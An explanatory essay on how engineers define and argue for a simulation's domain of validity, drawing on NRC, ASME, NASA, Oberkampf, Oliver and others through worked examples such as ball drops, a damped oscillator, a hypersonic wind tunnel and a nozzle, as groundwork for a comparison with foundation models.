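# Domain of validity for simulations and for general-purpose foundation models

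## What does it mean to say a simulation is valid within a domain?

A domain of validity is the set of conditions under which a model's predictions, and the uncertainties stated with them, are reliable. Engineers use the idea to decide when they may rely on a computer simulation of a bridge, a reactor or a spacecraft. A simulation is a computer program run to mimic an actual system, usually by solving equations that describe it. The question is whether the same idea can apply to foundation models, which people use for tasks that nobody tested beforehand. A foundation model is trained on broad data and then used or adapted for many different tasks; the large language models behind chat assistants are the best-known kind.

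To compare simulations with foundation models, we need a definite meaning of "valid" for simulations. Engineers who work on validation have mostly stopped using the word in its everyday sense, where people tend to call a model valid once and for all, as they would a proof. A small example can show why, but we need some vocabulary first.

### Two kinds of checking and two kinds of domain

The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is the process of determining whether a program correctly solves its equations. It includes checking that the code implements the intended algorithm and estimating how accurately the algorithm solves the equations for the output of interest. Neither step compares the results with the real world, so a program can solve its equations to ten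 decimal places and still give a wrong answer about a real bridge because the equations leave out the wind. Validation is the process of using measurements to determine how accurately a model represents reality "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model".

Validity depends on the intended use because a simulation has many outputs and a user typically cares about only a few. The output a user needs is the quantity of interest, for instance the peak temperature inside a heat shield. If a simulation gets that temperature right to within a few degrees but gets the time of the peak badly wrong, whether it is a good simulation depends on which of the two the engineer has to know. The intended use also determines which measurements count as evidence. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) on verification, validation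 and uncertainty quantification, gives the example of a traffic model that a city consults before building roads. Rush-hour data would test the model for that purpose, but data from a quiet Sunday morning would not.

The module uses a map in which each input to the model is an axis and every possible set of conditions is a point. Validation points are those at which somebody ran an experiment and compared the result with the model, and the region they span is the validation domain. The application domain, which ASME calls the intended-use domain, is the region in which people mean to use the model. It may lie wholly inside the validation domain, partly overlap it, or lie outside it. Predictions are interpolative inside the validation domain and extrapolative outside it.

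A domain of validity (engineering texts also say domain of applicability) is a claim about where a user can rely on a model's predictions and error bars, and someone has to argue for it. It is easy to confuse with the validation domain, which is where measurements were taken, or the application domain, which is where someone wants to use the model.

The central finding of *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), a chapter in a National Research Council report on the reliability of complex models, is that nobody can justify simply declaring a model "validated". A validation statement should specify the quantities of interest, the accuracy, and the domain of applicability for which it holds. This is because one can often demonstrate that a model fails to reproduce reality, but not that it succeeds in general. At most, there is evidence that its results will agree with reality to within a given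 uncertainty.

A usable statement of validity looks something like "the real value will be 5 ± 2, with probability 0.9". One user may decide that ±2 is accurate enough, while another, whose decision requires more precision, may decide that it isn't. Neither could judge this if an engineer reported only "we validated the code".

In some fields such a statement is easy to get. The National Research Council compares two ways of predicting tomorrow's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. One repeats today's high, and the other is the National Weather Service forecast, which draws on computational models and additional meteorological data. Ninety percent of actual temperatures fell within 14°F of the first prediction and within 6°F of the second. This comparison requires no understanding of the atmosphere or the forecasting model. A long record of forecasts and temperature readings is enough,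 because people test the forecast on the same sort of days they use it for. In most engineering problems, though, tests are few and expensive, and often nobody has measured the case of interest.

### The ball-drop example

The National Research Council illustrates that situation with a falling ball. Experimenters have a 60-metre tower, a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball. The quantity of interest is the time a softball would take to fall 100 metres.

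The model accounts for gravity and air resistance. For a sphere the usual textbook law makes the drag force ½·C·ρₐ·πR²·v², where C is a dimensionless drag coefficient, ρₐ the density of air, R the ball's radius and v its speed. The ball's mass is (4/3)πR³ρ, with ρ its density. Dividing the force by the mass gives the equation of motion:

dv/dt = g − (3/8) · C · (ρₐ/ρ) · v²/R

The ball's radius, the ball's density and the air's density are known inputs. The two uncertain parameters are the acceleration due to gravity, g, with an initial range of 8 to 12 m/s², and the drag coefficient, with an initial range of 0.2 to 2.0. Physicists know g far more precisely than that, but the example treats it as unknown so that it can stand in for physical constants that are uncertain in other applications.

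The model can give a rough answer before anyone drops a ball. Solving the equation for a softball of regulation size and weight, at the two extreme corners of those ranges, gives drop times from 100 metres of roughly 4.4 and 8.8 seconds. That spread is wide, but it might be good enough if the only question were whether the ball takes longer than 10 seconds. How accurate a model needs to be depends on the decision it is used for, so a poor model is sometimes enough.

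The experimenters calibrate the model to get a sharper answer, which means they use measurements to narrow the parameters. They drop the basketball and the baseball from 20, 40 and 60 metres, and the bowling ball from every multiple of 10 metres up to 60. They time each of the twelve drops with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1 seconds. The pairs of g and C consistent with all twelve times fill a small ellipse, which holds 95 percent of the probability, inside the original rectangle of possible pairs. Running the model for the softball with pairs drawn from the ellipse gives a much narrower band of drop times, which is the prediction with its uncertainty.

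The prediction extrapolates in two ways, since nobody has dropped anything from higher than 60 metres and nobody has dropped a softball. The band around the prediction doesn't account for either extrapolation. It reflects only the uncertainty in g and C, carried forward to 100 metres on the assumption that the equation holds there as well as it did on the tower.

The National Research Council describes two domains of applicability that one might draw from the same twelve drops. The conservative one contains only basketballs, baseballs and bowling balls dropped from between 10 and 60 metres. Someone using it would not vouch for the stated uncertainty for a softball at 40 metres, let alone at 100. The liberal one contains any ball that lies inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls on a plot of radius against density, as the softball does. One could then argue for trusting the softball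 prediction at 40 metres or even at 100, but the triangle does not account for height, so going 40 metres beyond the tested range would need a separate argument.

The data don't determine which of these two domains is right. The conservative domain is nearly useless because it allows predictions only for cases close to those already measured, where a model has little advantage over a table of the measurements. The liberal domain is useful, but it assumes that radius and density are the only differences between balls that affect how they fall, and the drops never tested that assumption. A softball also differs from the other three in surface smoothness. Experience suggests that the drag coefficient depends on smoothness and speed, yet the model uses a single value of C for every ball at every speed. A leather basketball and a rubber one of equal size and weight occupy the same point on the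 plot, so the plot can't show any difference in how they fall. The Council considers it an open research question how to widen the error bars for such differences.

A cruder model shows the same problem. Suppose the experimenters leave out air resistance and calibrate g on the bowling ball alone. The model then predicts bowling-ball drops quite well, because air resistance barely affects a heavy ball on a short fall, and those drops give no hint that something is missing. Drops of the basketball and the baseball reveal the error. The experimenters can patch the model by adding a correction to the drop time, proportional to the height, with a factor that depends on the ball's radius and density. The patched model fits all three balls much better and also predicts the softball's drop time, with wider error bars. But the correction has no physical derivation, and the National Research Council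 rates its predictions below those of the drag model, especially for falls from greater heights. So two models can agree with the same measurements and still deserve different domains of validity. The physics in a model is one reason engineers trust it beyond the tests.

### Accuracy at points, and between them

In the ball-drop example, the tested conditions are few enough to list. Engineers more often face dozens of inputs, and are then tempted to describe a validated range instead. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview from NAFEMS, an association of engineers who use simulation, Gregory Westwater of Emerson Automation Solutions asks whether validating a simulation at room temperature, 400°F and 800°F also validates it for everything in between.

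William Oberkampf, a consultant and co-author of a textbook on verification and validation, uses "validation" to mean only assessing a model's accuracy, without judging the model good, bad or adequate. Each experiment measures how far the model is from reality at one point in a space whose axes are all the characteristics of the system (geometry, material properties) and all the conditions acting on it (loads, temperatures, flow rates). The validation domain is the region these points enclose, though strictly speaking nobody has assessed the model's accuracy between them. ASME (2026) similarly describes its standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer as quantifying accuracy for a specified variable at a specified validation point.

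To predict what happens between tested conditions, engineers run the model again at the new conditions. Oberkampf accepts interpolation as a rough description of this, but points out that an engineer who interpolated would estimate a value from the two nearest measurements without using the simulation. Running the model again is a new calculation, which can introduce its own errors. If a beam bends only slightly at both tested loads, a small-deflection theory may work for both. But a model's assumptions can also fail in the middle of a region whose edges look fine, for instance where a flow changes from smooth to turbulent, and then good agreement at the edges is weak evidence of accuracy in the interior.

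Oberkampf calls it "not a very good assumption" that accuracy stays constant across the domain. An engineer with five validation points will find five different accuracies, because every model contains approximations that hold better in some places than in others. The engineer can sensibly interpolate the error by fitting a function through the errors measured at those points and reading off an estimate anywhere inside the domain. This estimate measures model-form uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from the model's assumptions and approximations, and the engineer adds it to the margin on the prediction. NAFEMS elsewhere describes the result as an "error surface" that accompanies every prediction.

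The measurements used to build such a surface also contain errors. Westwater recalls sets of tests in which eight conditions agreed with the simulation to within 5 percent and a ninth was off by 15 percent, until his team repeated the ninth test twice and the gap closed. Without the repeats, the surface would have shown an experimental error as a weakness in the model. Scattered data can also hide a model's real errors.

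In Oberkampf's account, validity is a matter of degree, because a model can be more accurate in some parts of the validation domain than in others, and whether it is accurate enough at a given point depends on the user's tolerance for error. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as the region of inputs for which the model's responses "compare favorably" with the thing it represents, which excludes tested conditions where the model did badly. Oberkampf includes those conditions and attaches a large error to them. His version seems more useful because it separates what engineers measured from the judgement of whether the result is good enough, though NASA's is closer to what a project manager wants. Both are legitimate, so a reader who sees "within the validation domain" in a report should check which definition its author used.

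NASA requires a project to record the domain of validation. The project must then either use the model within that domain and for its permitted purposes, or attach a warning to the results that states which limit it exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. NASA therefore allows extrapolation, as long as the project discloses it.

ASME's and NASA's standards both treat validation as relative to an intended use and to the conditions in which the model has been compared with the world, and they treat predictions outside those conditions as a separate case. These positions are current. NASA approved the present revision of its standard in March 2024 and has since drafted a handbook for complying with it (NASA, 2026). The next edition of ASME's terminology standard, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022),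 is due in 2027.

### Nearness

All of this depends on being able to tell whether a new case is inside the tested region, or at least close to it. With two axes and three balls, a glance at the plot seems to be enough. This gets hard with many axes, and the National Academies acknowledge in their glossary that it may be difficult in practice to tell whether a particular prediction is an interpolation.

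The ball-drop example shows that the difficulty arises even with few axes. A golf ball is smaller than any of the tested balls, so it lies outside the triangle of radius and density, and the National Research Council treats it as a case for great caution. Yet radius and density appear in the drag equation above only as a product. By regulation sizes and weights, that product is about 24 kilograms per square metre for a golf ball and about 25 for a baseball, so in the equation a golf ball is nearly equivalent to one of the balls that were dropped. But a golf ball also has dimples, which change its drag, and in that respect it is unlike all three tested balls. How close it is to the tests therefore depends on which of its properties are used as axes.

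The height of the fall has the same ambiguity. A drop from 100 metres is 40 metres higher than any from the tower, but air resistance depends on speed, and the softball is light enough for the air to hold it back. With a drag coefficient of 0.5, typical for a smooth sphere, the softball would be moving at about 27 metres per second after falling 100 metres, and the bowling ball at about 33 after falling 60. Measured by speed, the softball stays within the range the tests covered. Someone confident that speed is the right axis will worry less about the extra height, but that confidence comes from physics, because the drop times alone could not justify it.

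Engineers can partly judge whether a new case is close enough to the validation domain. They can vary an input such as density and see how much the prediction changes, which gives some idea of how large a change in that input still counts as small. But this explores only the model, so it cannot reveal the effect of a property the model leaves out, such as texture. They can also choose axes that describe physical regimes, such as whether the material melts or the flow turns turbulent, and distrust any prediction that crosses from one regime into another. Choosing those axes requires expert judgement, which other experts may dispute. Oberkampf, asked how to tell whether a case is close enough, asks in return what "close" means in a space of many dimensions, and remarks that engineers extrapolate far more often than they think.

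According to the National Research Council, most practitioners recognise the importance of both how close the measurements are to the intended use and the domain of applicability that depends on this closeness, but "rigorous mathematical definitions and quantifications remain an unsolved problem."

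## Why are simulations trusted outside the conditions they were tested in?

Engineers often have to predict things nobody has measured. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) treats this as the normal case, since nobody needs to predict something they can look up. So foundation models aren't unusual merely because people use them outside the conditions they were tested in. If simulations deserve more trust there, it is because engineers have some reason to expect them to keep working.

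### Ageing in a reactor

*Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance using Experimental Data* (King, Arsenlis and colleagues) describes a case where engineers can't avoid extrapolating. The nuclear industry wants to run existing reactors for up to 80 years, and radiation slowly changes the materials inside them. A neutron experiment on one material can take up to seven years, including irradiation, the wait for the sample to become less radioactive, and examination. Existing facilities can't reach the highest doses of interest in a reasonable time or at a modest cost.

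Researchers therefore also bombard samples with beams of ions, which knock atoms out of place 100 to 1,000 times faster than neutrons do. But neutrons, unlike ions, also turn some atoms into other elements and change the material's chemistry while they damage it. This leaves two gaps, one between the ion data and the neutron data, and one between the neutron data and doses that no neutron experiment has reached. To cross them, researchers plan to build a physical model of how the material responds to the ion beam and check it against the beam experiments. They then replace the beam with reactor conditions and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

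The model has to be physical because, as the two ball-drop models illustrated, fitting the same measurements doesn't settle which model to trust beyond them. King and colleagues show a straight line and a quadratic curve that fit the same points equally well but diverge widely outside their range. Including physics in a model rules out many of the curves that would otherwise fit.

### Reliable theory and embedded models

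Oliver and colleagues explain where this constraint comes from. They say most models of physical systems combine a theory that nobody doubts in the circumstances, such as the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, with a less reliable embedded model. The embedded model is needed because the theory usually leaves something out. For example, conservation of momentum determines how a beam moves once the stresses in it are known, but not how much stress a given amount of stretching produces. Engineers fill the gap with the embedded model, which may be an approximation, an empirical correlation or an interpolation of data.

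In symbols, the theory is

R(u, τ; r) = 0

where u is the state of the system, r the scenario (its shape, the loads on it and so on), and τ the quantity the theory needs but doesn't supply, such as the stress. The embedded model supplies it approximately:

τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ)

Here θ stands for parameters that engineers calibrate, and s for the scenario variables that matter to the embedded model. The argument for extrapolating depends on s being different from r. For a building, r includes the whole structure and its loads, while s for the embedded elasticity model includes only local variables, such as the strain and temperature at a point in the steel. The building is new, but its steel may stretch no further than samples have stretched in a laboratory. The prediction then extrapolates in r, where it relies on the reliable theory, while the doubtful part of the model stays within its tested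 range.

Oliver and colleagues require that engineers not use an embedded model outside the range in which they calibrated and tested it. Engineers can check this after the run by looking at the strains in the solution. The softball in the ball-drop example passes such a check if speed is the variable that matters to the drag law. For some embedded models, however, nobody has yet worked out which variables define the range. A purely empirical model has no reliable theory around it, which is one reason to ask whether there are comparable grounds for trusting learned models outside the conditions they were tested in.

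Since embedded models are imperfect, engineers also need an estimate of how wrong they are. Kennedy and O'Hagan's widely used method adds a statistical correction to the simulation's output, fitted to the gap between output and measurements. This doesn't help with a quantity nobody has measured, because there is no gap to fit. Oliver and colleagues instead put the error term, εₘ, inside the embedded model, where the error arises:

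R(u, τₘ + εₘ; r) = 0
y = Y(u, τₘ + εₘ; r)
q = Q(u, τₘ + εₘ; r)

Y and Q compute the measured quantities y and the quantity of interest q from the same state. Measurements of y therefore provide information about εₘ, and εₘ affects q.

In calibration, the first of the procedure's three steps, engineers use Bayesian inference to estimate the parameters of the embedded model and of its error term. In validation, the second step, they check whether every measurement, including those used for calibration, is a plausible outcome of the model with all its uncertainties. For each measurement, they compute the probability, under the model, of outcomes less likely than the one observed, and they reject the model if this probability is very small, say below 0.05 or 0.01. Passing this check means only that they have not yet ruled the model out.

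In the last step, predictive assessment, engineers check whether the tests were relevant to the prediction. Suppose the quantity of interest depends strongly on the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, and none of the measurements were sensitive to that rate. The prediction then depends on a guess, however well the model fitted the measurements. An untested parameter would not be a problem if its value were well known, like the speed of light. Engineers also check that each embedded model stays within its range.

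### The oscillator

Oliver and colleagues try this out on a mass attached to a spring and a damper. The reliable theory is Newton's second law:

m·ẍ = f_s + f_d

The embedded models are the usual linear ones, f_s = −kx for the spring and f_d = −cẋ for the damper, with k and c unknown. The damper model is wrong because, in the true system, the damping fluid warms up as it absorbs energy, and c changes with the fluid's temperature. The researchers generated artificial measurements from the true system for masses of 1 and 2, recording the position of each mass at eight moments after its release and adding a little noise. The quantity of interest is the maximum velocity of a mass of 5, released from rest at x = 4.

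They consider what a modeller could conclude in three states of knowledge. A modeller who is confident that the linear models are right only has to calibrate k and c. The data for a mass of 1 give a k of about 2.95, close to its true value of 3, and a c of about 0.8. The resulting curve looks like a good fit, but several of the measurements used to calibrate it have a plausibility of about one in a million or less. The misses are small compared with the motion but much larger than the measurement noise, the only source of error this modeller allows for. With no explanation for the misses, the modeller can't say how large they will be for a mass of 5.

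A modeller who suspects the damper but doesn't know what is wrong with it could treat c as random, with enough variation to cover the data. Oliver and colleagues would still refuse to extrapolate, however good the fit, because nobody would know whether the variation grows or shrinks with mass.

Suppose the modeller has noticed the damper getting warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should warm less and c should vary less. The variation needed for a light mass should then be more than enough for a heavy one. With c varying randomly and the model calibrated on a mass of 1, every measurement has a plausibility of at least about 0.4, and so do the measurements for a mass of 2, which the calibration didn't use. To test whether c varies less for a heavier mass, the researchers calibrate the model separately on the mass of 2. The standard deviation of c falls from about 0.041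 to 0.023, as expected. They then predict the velocity for a mass of 5, and the model gives reasonable probability to the region containing the true value.

The last two modellers have the same data and the same equations, including the same random c, and differ only in that one of them knows the damper gets warm. That knowledge is enough for Oliver and colleagues to accept a prediction they would otherwise refuse to make. If the hypothesis is right, a mass of 5 puts the damper through a narrower range of temperatures than the tests did, so the new mass doesn't take the doubtful part of the model outside the conditions it was tested in.

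The example is weak evidence that the procedure works on real systems, because the researchers wrote the true system themselves and inferred a trend from two masses. The procedure also depends on outside knowledge that it doesn't test. If some unrecognised effect mattered only for heavy masses, the measurements would not detect it, and the predictive assessment would not show that the measurements were inadequate. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge this problem of "unknown unknowns".

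### Extrapolating the error

Engineers often know that a model is inaccurate without knowing why. Roy and Oberkampf (2011) offer a procedure for that situation in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*. Oberkampf's method inside the validation domain was to fit a function through the errors at the tested points, and he and Roy extend that function beyond those points.

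At each tested condition, engineers run the simulation many times, varying the inputs as they vary in the experiment. They plot the results as a cumulative distribution F, which gives the fraction of results below each value, and plot the measurements in the same way as a staircase, Sₙ. The area between the two curves measures the disagreement:

d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

The metric d has the same units as the quantity of interest and reflects differences in spread as well as in the average. Engineers fit a regression to the values of d and use it to estimate d at the condition they care about. They then add the upper half of a statistical prediction interval, which widens with distance from the data. They use the total as their estimate of model-form uncertainty and extend the prediction by that amount on both sides.

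Roy and Oberkampf's example is a wind tunnel that runs at eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands through the nozzle, and below 80 K it can condense, which spoils the flow and can damage whatever is in the tunnel. Engineers need to know whether they can be 95 percent confident that the air will stay at or above 80 K when the supply pressure is 20 megapascals (MPa). One run of the simulation with nominal inputs gives 85.3 K, which looks safe.

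Two of the inputs are uncertain, though. The temperature of the supply air varies from run to run around 1,200 K, with a standard deviation of 40 K. The effective radius of the test section is between 0.13 and 0.14 metres, depending on whether the thin layer of slow air along the wall is smooth or turbulent, which is unknown. Roy and Oberkampf treat the temperature as random and give it a probability distribution. They treat the radius as unknown and give it only a range, without assigning probabilities to the values in it. The answer is therefore a range of probabilities.

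The validation tests at 7, 10 and 12 MPa give d values of 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 K. A straight line fitted to these values predicts 2.30 K at 20 MPa, with a 95 percent prediction interval of ±0.97 K. Adding the 0.97 K to the prediction gives an allowance of 3.27 K for model form, and Roy and Oberkampf add another 0.86 K for numerical error. They conclude that the chance of the temperature falling below 80 K could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent, and that the supply air should be hotter. By a rough calculation, run-to-run variation in supply temperature alone would put that chance at about 3 percent.

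Roy and Oberkampf generated the measurements in this example by adding an assumed bias and random error to the simulation's own output, so the example shows how to do the arithmetic but not whether the method would capture a real model's errors. The fitted line slopes downwards, so the central estimate of the error at 20 MPa is smaller than at any of the tested pressures. The prediction interval compensates by being wide, because three points are too few to estimate well how far a fourth might fall from the line. But it assumes that the straight line continues. All three tests were at pressures low enough for the wall layer to be smooth, while at 20 MPa it may be turbulent. The range of radii allows for one effect of turbulence. If turbulence introduced some other error into the model, the three tests would not reveal it.

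By the standard of Oliver and colleagues, this extrapolates an unexplained error, which they say nobody can do with confidence. Their standard seems right for deciding when to trust a prediction. Still, an engineer who doesn't know the cause of the error has to put some margin on the prediction, and a margin based on past errors is better than none. According to King and colleagues, the most common practice is to calibrate the model and assume that its form is perfect. Roy and Oberkampf's method at least extrapolates the known errors to the new conditions. They say that it works only if the tests measured the same quantity that engineers want to predict, and that it doesn't cover data from distantly related systems, which make up much of the evidence in large projects.

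### Building up from parts

For complex systems, engineers organise the evidence as a validation hierarchy. They divide the system into subsystems and components until they reach problems simple enough to test one physical effect at a time. King and colleagues show a hierarchy for a hypersonic cruise missile. The whole missile is at the top, followed by subsystems such as the structure and the heat protection. The next level has benchmark cases that combine a few effects, such as fast airflow over a surface that burns away. The bottom level has single effects, such as smooth hypersonic flow over a simple body.

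Oliver and colleagues describe the same structure as a pyramid. Tests at the bottom are cheap, numerous and well controlled, so they are good for calibrating embedded models. Tests near the top are expensive, scarce and harder to instrument, and too much happens in them at once for calibration to work well. But only they can reveal effects that nobody thought to model. For instance, if a model of a seal leaves out temperature, bench tests at room temperature will never expose the omission. A test of the full system at operating temperature could, but only if it measures something sensitive to the seal.

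The weakness of the hierarchy is that accurate models of the parts don't guarantee an accurate model of the whole. Some effects may interact only at the higher levels, where there may be no data. Oberkampf (2007), in *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering*, reports that in the experience of Sandia National Laboratories, which simulates US nuclear weapons, model accuracy in such cases "is commonly poor". This is a practitioner's judgement, given on a slide without supporting figures, but it comes from people with good reason to want the hierarchy to work. It suggests that engineers should count good component tests as support for a system-level prediction only if they also have reason to think the simulation correctly represents how the parts interact.

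### Recording the distance

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, Easterling's *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Methods* (2001), calls the step from tested to untested conditions an inferential link and warns that it may rest on untestable assumptions. Engineers can shorten the link by testing closer to the intended use, which for nuclear weapons, he notes, would at the extreme mean resuming underground tests. Easterling also argues against treating validation as pass or fail. A standard statistical test rejects a model only if the data contradict the hypothesis that its average error is zero. Noisy data rarely do, so a model with widely scattered errors can pass more easily than a more accurate one.

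Sandia's answer to the question of how far is too far was to stop looking for a single number. In NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, the explanation is that no metric yet settles the question, so projects use expert judgement to record how far a prediction lies from the validation data. The best-known tool for this is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed for simulations aimed at a particular engineering application. It is a scoring table for the modelling effort, and it has six rows:

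- how faithfully the simulation represents the system's geometry
- how good its physics and material models are
- whether the code solves its equations correctly
- how large the numerical errors are in the particular solution
- how thoroughly engineers have compared results with experiments
- how well they have analysed the uncertainties

Each row gets a level from 0 to 3. At level 0 there is little or no assessment and the project relies on personal judgement. Level 1 requires some informal assessment and internal peer review. At level 2 some of the assessment is formal, with some external review, and at level 3 independent outsiders have reviewed essentially all of it. Two rows cover distance from the data. The physics row covers how far the project is extrapolating from its calibration and validation data, and the validation row covers how relevant the experiments were to the application.

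A high score doesn't mean that the prediction is accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues say that the table doesn't assess whether the predictions or the engineered system meet their requirements, and they recommend against combining the six scores. Managers tend to ask for one number anyway, so Oberkampf and colleagues suggest always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together, so that a good average can't hide a low score in one row. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, by Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, presents a later version and describes the tool as a way to elicit expert opinion, used at Sandia mainly for nuclear weapons simulations.

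For the reasons above, it is hard to avoid relying on experts to fill in a table, even in a field with so much mathematics. The oscillator prediction depended on somebody understanding why a damper warms up, and no statistic computed from the data could have replaced that understanding. King and colleagues call extrapolation "more of a physics endeavor than a statistics endeavor", so they give peer review a central role. Experts should examine whether the model contains all the relevant physics, and the record should let others trace their reasoning.

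### Whether anyone can validate such a model

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, and they reject both terms. They were writing about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which governments used to judge sites for nuclear waste.

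Their main reason is that natural systems are open, whereas a mathematical proof is closed because its premises contain everything relevant. A groundwater model needs rock properties that people have measured in only a few places, usually at a much smaller scale than the blocks of ground in the model. It also depends on auxiliary assumptions that may not hold at a new site. Modellers who give in to the temptation to conclude that a model is right because its output matches observations commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since an incorrect model might match too. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out without anyone noticing.

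Oreskes and colleagues describe how hydrologists would tune a model on one part of the data and then "verify" it on the rest. The second comparison usually went badly, so the hydrologists tuned the model again, which made the check part of the calibration. The paper's term for the result is "forced empirical adequacy". Even a match with the past obtained without retuning doesn't guarantee future performance, because an input error too small to notice over the historical record can grow over a much longer period, and the natural system may change.

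*Ground-water models* (1993) warned that the public takes "validated" to mean "correct", whatever caveats the modellers attach. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential while others considered it impossible.

Engineers reply that they were never trying to prove models true. Oberkampf and colleagues write that engineering is concerned with whether predictions are useful for decisions and accurate enough, not with "the philosophical concept of 'truth' as in science". Oliver and colleagues point out that Newtonian mechanics is false by the strict standard of scientific theories, yet people use it routinely and its predictions are valid wherever its flaws don't significantly affect the answer. On this view, engineers validate a prediction of a particular quantity for a particular purpose. That largely answers the complaint about the word "validation", at least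 when engineers use it this carefully. Oreskes and colleagues were attacking official definitions that claimed more, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, under which a validated model gives "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system".

The reply doesn't answer the point about the future. A useful prediction also has to be right, and if several models fit the data but disagree about the application, calling validation a practical matter doesn't help to choose between them. It helps to have both theory that rules some of them out and evidence that the doubtful parts of the model stay within their tested range. Engineers can often get both for a manufactured system, because they chose its parts and can test them separately. Getting both is much harder for a mountain. King and colleagues report that the 2008 analysis behind the licence application for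 the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 392 uncertain inputs.

It also matters whether a model can be corrected over time. King and colleagues compare predicting reactor ageing to forecasting hurricanes, where forecasters keep adding new observations and the uncertainty shrinks as the storm approaches land. Reactor operators can similarly measure a reactor's materials as they age and correct the model, so they never have to trust the full 80-year extrapolation at once. People deciding whether to bury waste, however, must commit before most of the relevant measurements exist.

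## How are general-purpose simulation codes validated?

Most of the models discussed so far were built to study one kind of system. Many engineers instead buy a general-purpose program, called a code. One commercial fluid-dynamics code can calculate the flow of air over an aircraft wing, blood in an artery or hot gas in a kiln. Finite-element codes, which divide a solid into many small pieces and solve for the forces on each, are just as general. The companies that sell these codes don't know what their customers will use them for. So engineers faced the problem of validating general-purpose tools long before foundation models existed, and they have a working solution.

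According to Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), nobody validates a general-purpose simulation code as a whole. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, they tell software companies and their customers that it is practically impossible to test every combination of physics, geometry and boundary conditions. Their examples of ineffective practice include expecting accurate results from "every advertised option in the code".

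### Code, model and calculation

The code is the program, and the model is the set of equations and assumptions that a user picks for a particular case. A calculation is one run of the code on one model. Users make most of their choices in an input file. For fluids, an important choice is the turbulence model. Air moving past a wing is full of eddies too small for a practical calculation to follow, so the code usually solves equations for the averaged flow and includes a turbulence model to represent the effect of the eddies. Commercial codes typically offer several turbulence models, each of which has worked in some cases and failed in others.

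Checking that a code solves its equations correctly is a matter of mathematics, so the evidence isn't specific to one application, such as wings or kilns. One technique is the method of manufactured solutions, in which the tester chooses a solution and then works out which problem it solves. Suppose a code is meant to solve the equation u″ = 0. The tester picks u = sin x, whose second derivative is −sin x, and adds −sin x to the right-hand side, so that sin x becomes an exact solution. The code should then return sin x, with an error that shrinks as fast as theory predicts when the tester refines the grid of points where the code computes its answer. Oberkampf and colleagues report that Knupp and Salari tried the method on 21 coding mistakes, and it caught every one that made a code solve its equations wrongly.

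This evidence has limits too. On one view, testers may claim verification only for the combinations of options they have tried, and a modified code counts as a new one. Oberkampf and colleagues prefer to compare verification to building a legal case, because testers can prove a code wrong but effectively can't prove it right. They cite a seven-year study of more than 100 scientific codes in regular use, from which Hatton concluded that users should treat the results of many such packages with as much disbelief as those of an unconfirmed physical experiment.

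A correct code can still produce an inaccurate calculation, so Roache (2008), in *Validation*, treats calculation verification as a separate subject. For each new problem, the user estimates the numerical error, usually by repeating the run on finer grids and seeing how much the answer changes. Even if that error is small, the turbulence model could still be an inaccurate description of the airflow.

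Only comparison with measurements can show whether a model describes reality accurately, so validation tests the model. The definitions that Oberkampf and colleagues adopt from the US Department of Defense and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics also apply verification to the program and validation to the model. Engineers often use the terms more loosely, and Roache himself writes of "code/model validation".

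### One code, two input files

Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, give an example that shows what carries over from one use of a code to another. In it, hypothetical tests measure a nozzle's thrust at supply pressures from 1 to 3 MPa. Suppose an engineer has two input files for this nozzle, identical except that one sets the pressure to 2.2 MPa and the other to 6 MPa.

The evidence that the code solves its equations correctly applies to both files because they use the same options, but the engineer has to verify each calculation separately. The layer of slow gas along the wall gets thinner as the pressure rises, so a grid that is fine enough at 2.2 MPa may be too coarse at 6 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf estimated the numerical uncertainty of the 6 MPa prediction at 36.8 newtons (N).

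The comparison with experiments carries over only in part. The method is the one from the wind tunnel. At the five tested pressures, the disagreement d was between 23.0 and 28.8 N, and a straight line fitted to the five values gives

d̂ = 20.28 + 2.56·p₀

where p₀ is the supply pressure in MPa. At 6 MPa the line gives 35.6 N, and the 95 percent prediction interval adds 9.7 N, for a total allowance of 45.3 N. The same arithmetic at 2.2 MPa gives 25.9 N plus 3.9 N, or about 30 N. The interval is two and a half times as wide for the second file because 6 MPa is so far from the data.

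There is also a physical reason to doubt that the error will keep following the line. If the gas temperature and the nozzle's shape stay the same, going from 3 to 6 MPa doubles the gas's density and therefore its Reynolds number, which measures a flow's momentum relative to its viscosity and largely governs when the flow becomes turbulent. Nobody has compared the turbulence model with measurements of this nozzle at a Reynolds number that high. Other customers may have used the same model successfully on wings, but that supports using it here only if someone can argue that the two flows are similar in the ways that affect the model's accuracy.

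Validation depends on the output being predicted as much as on the pressure. Thrust depends mostly on the supply pressure and the size of the nozzle's throat, so good agreement in five thrust tests is weak evidence about the turbulence model. If the engineer also wants to predict wall temperature, which depends heavily on turbulence, the thrust tests don't validate the calculation even at 2.2 MPa.

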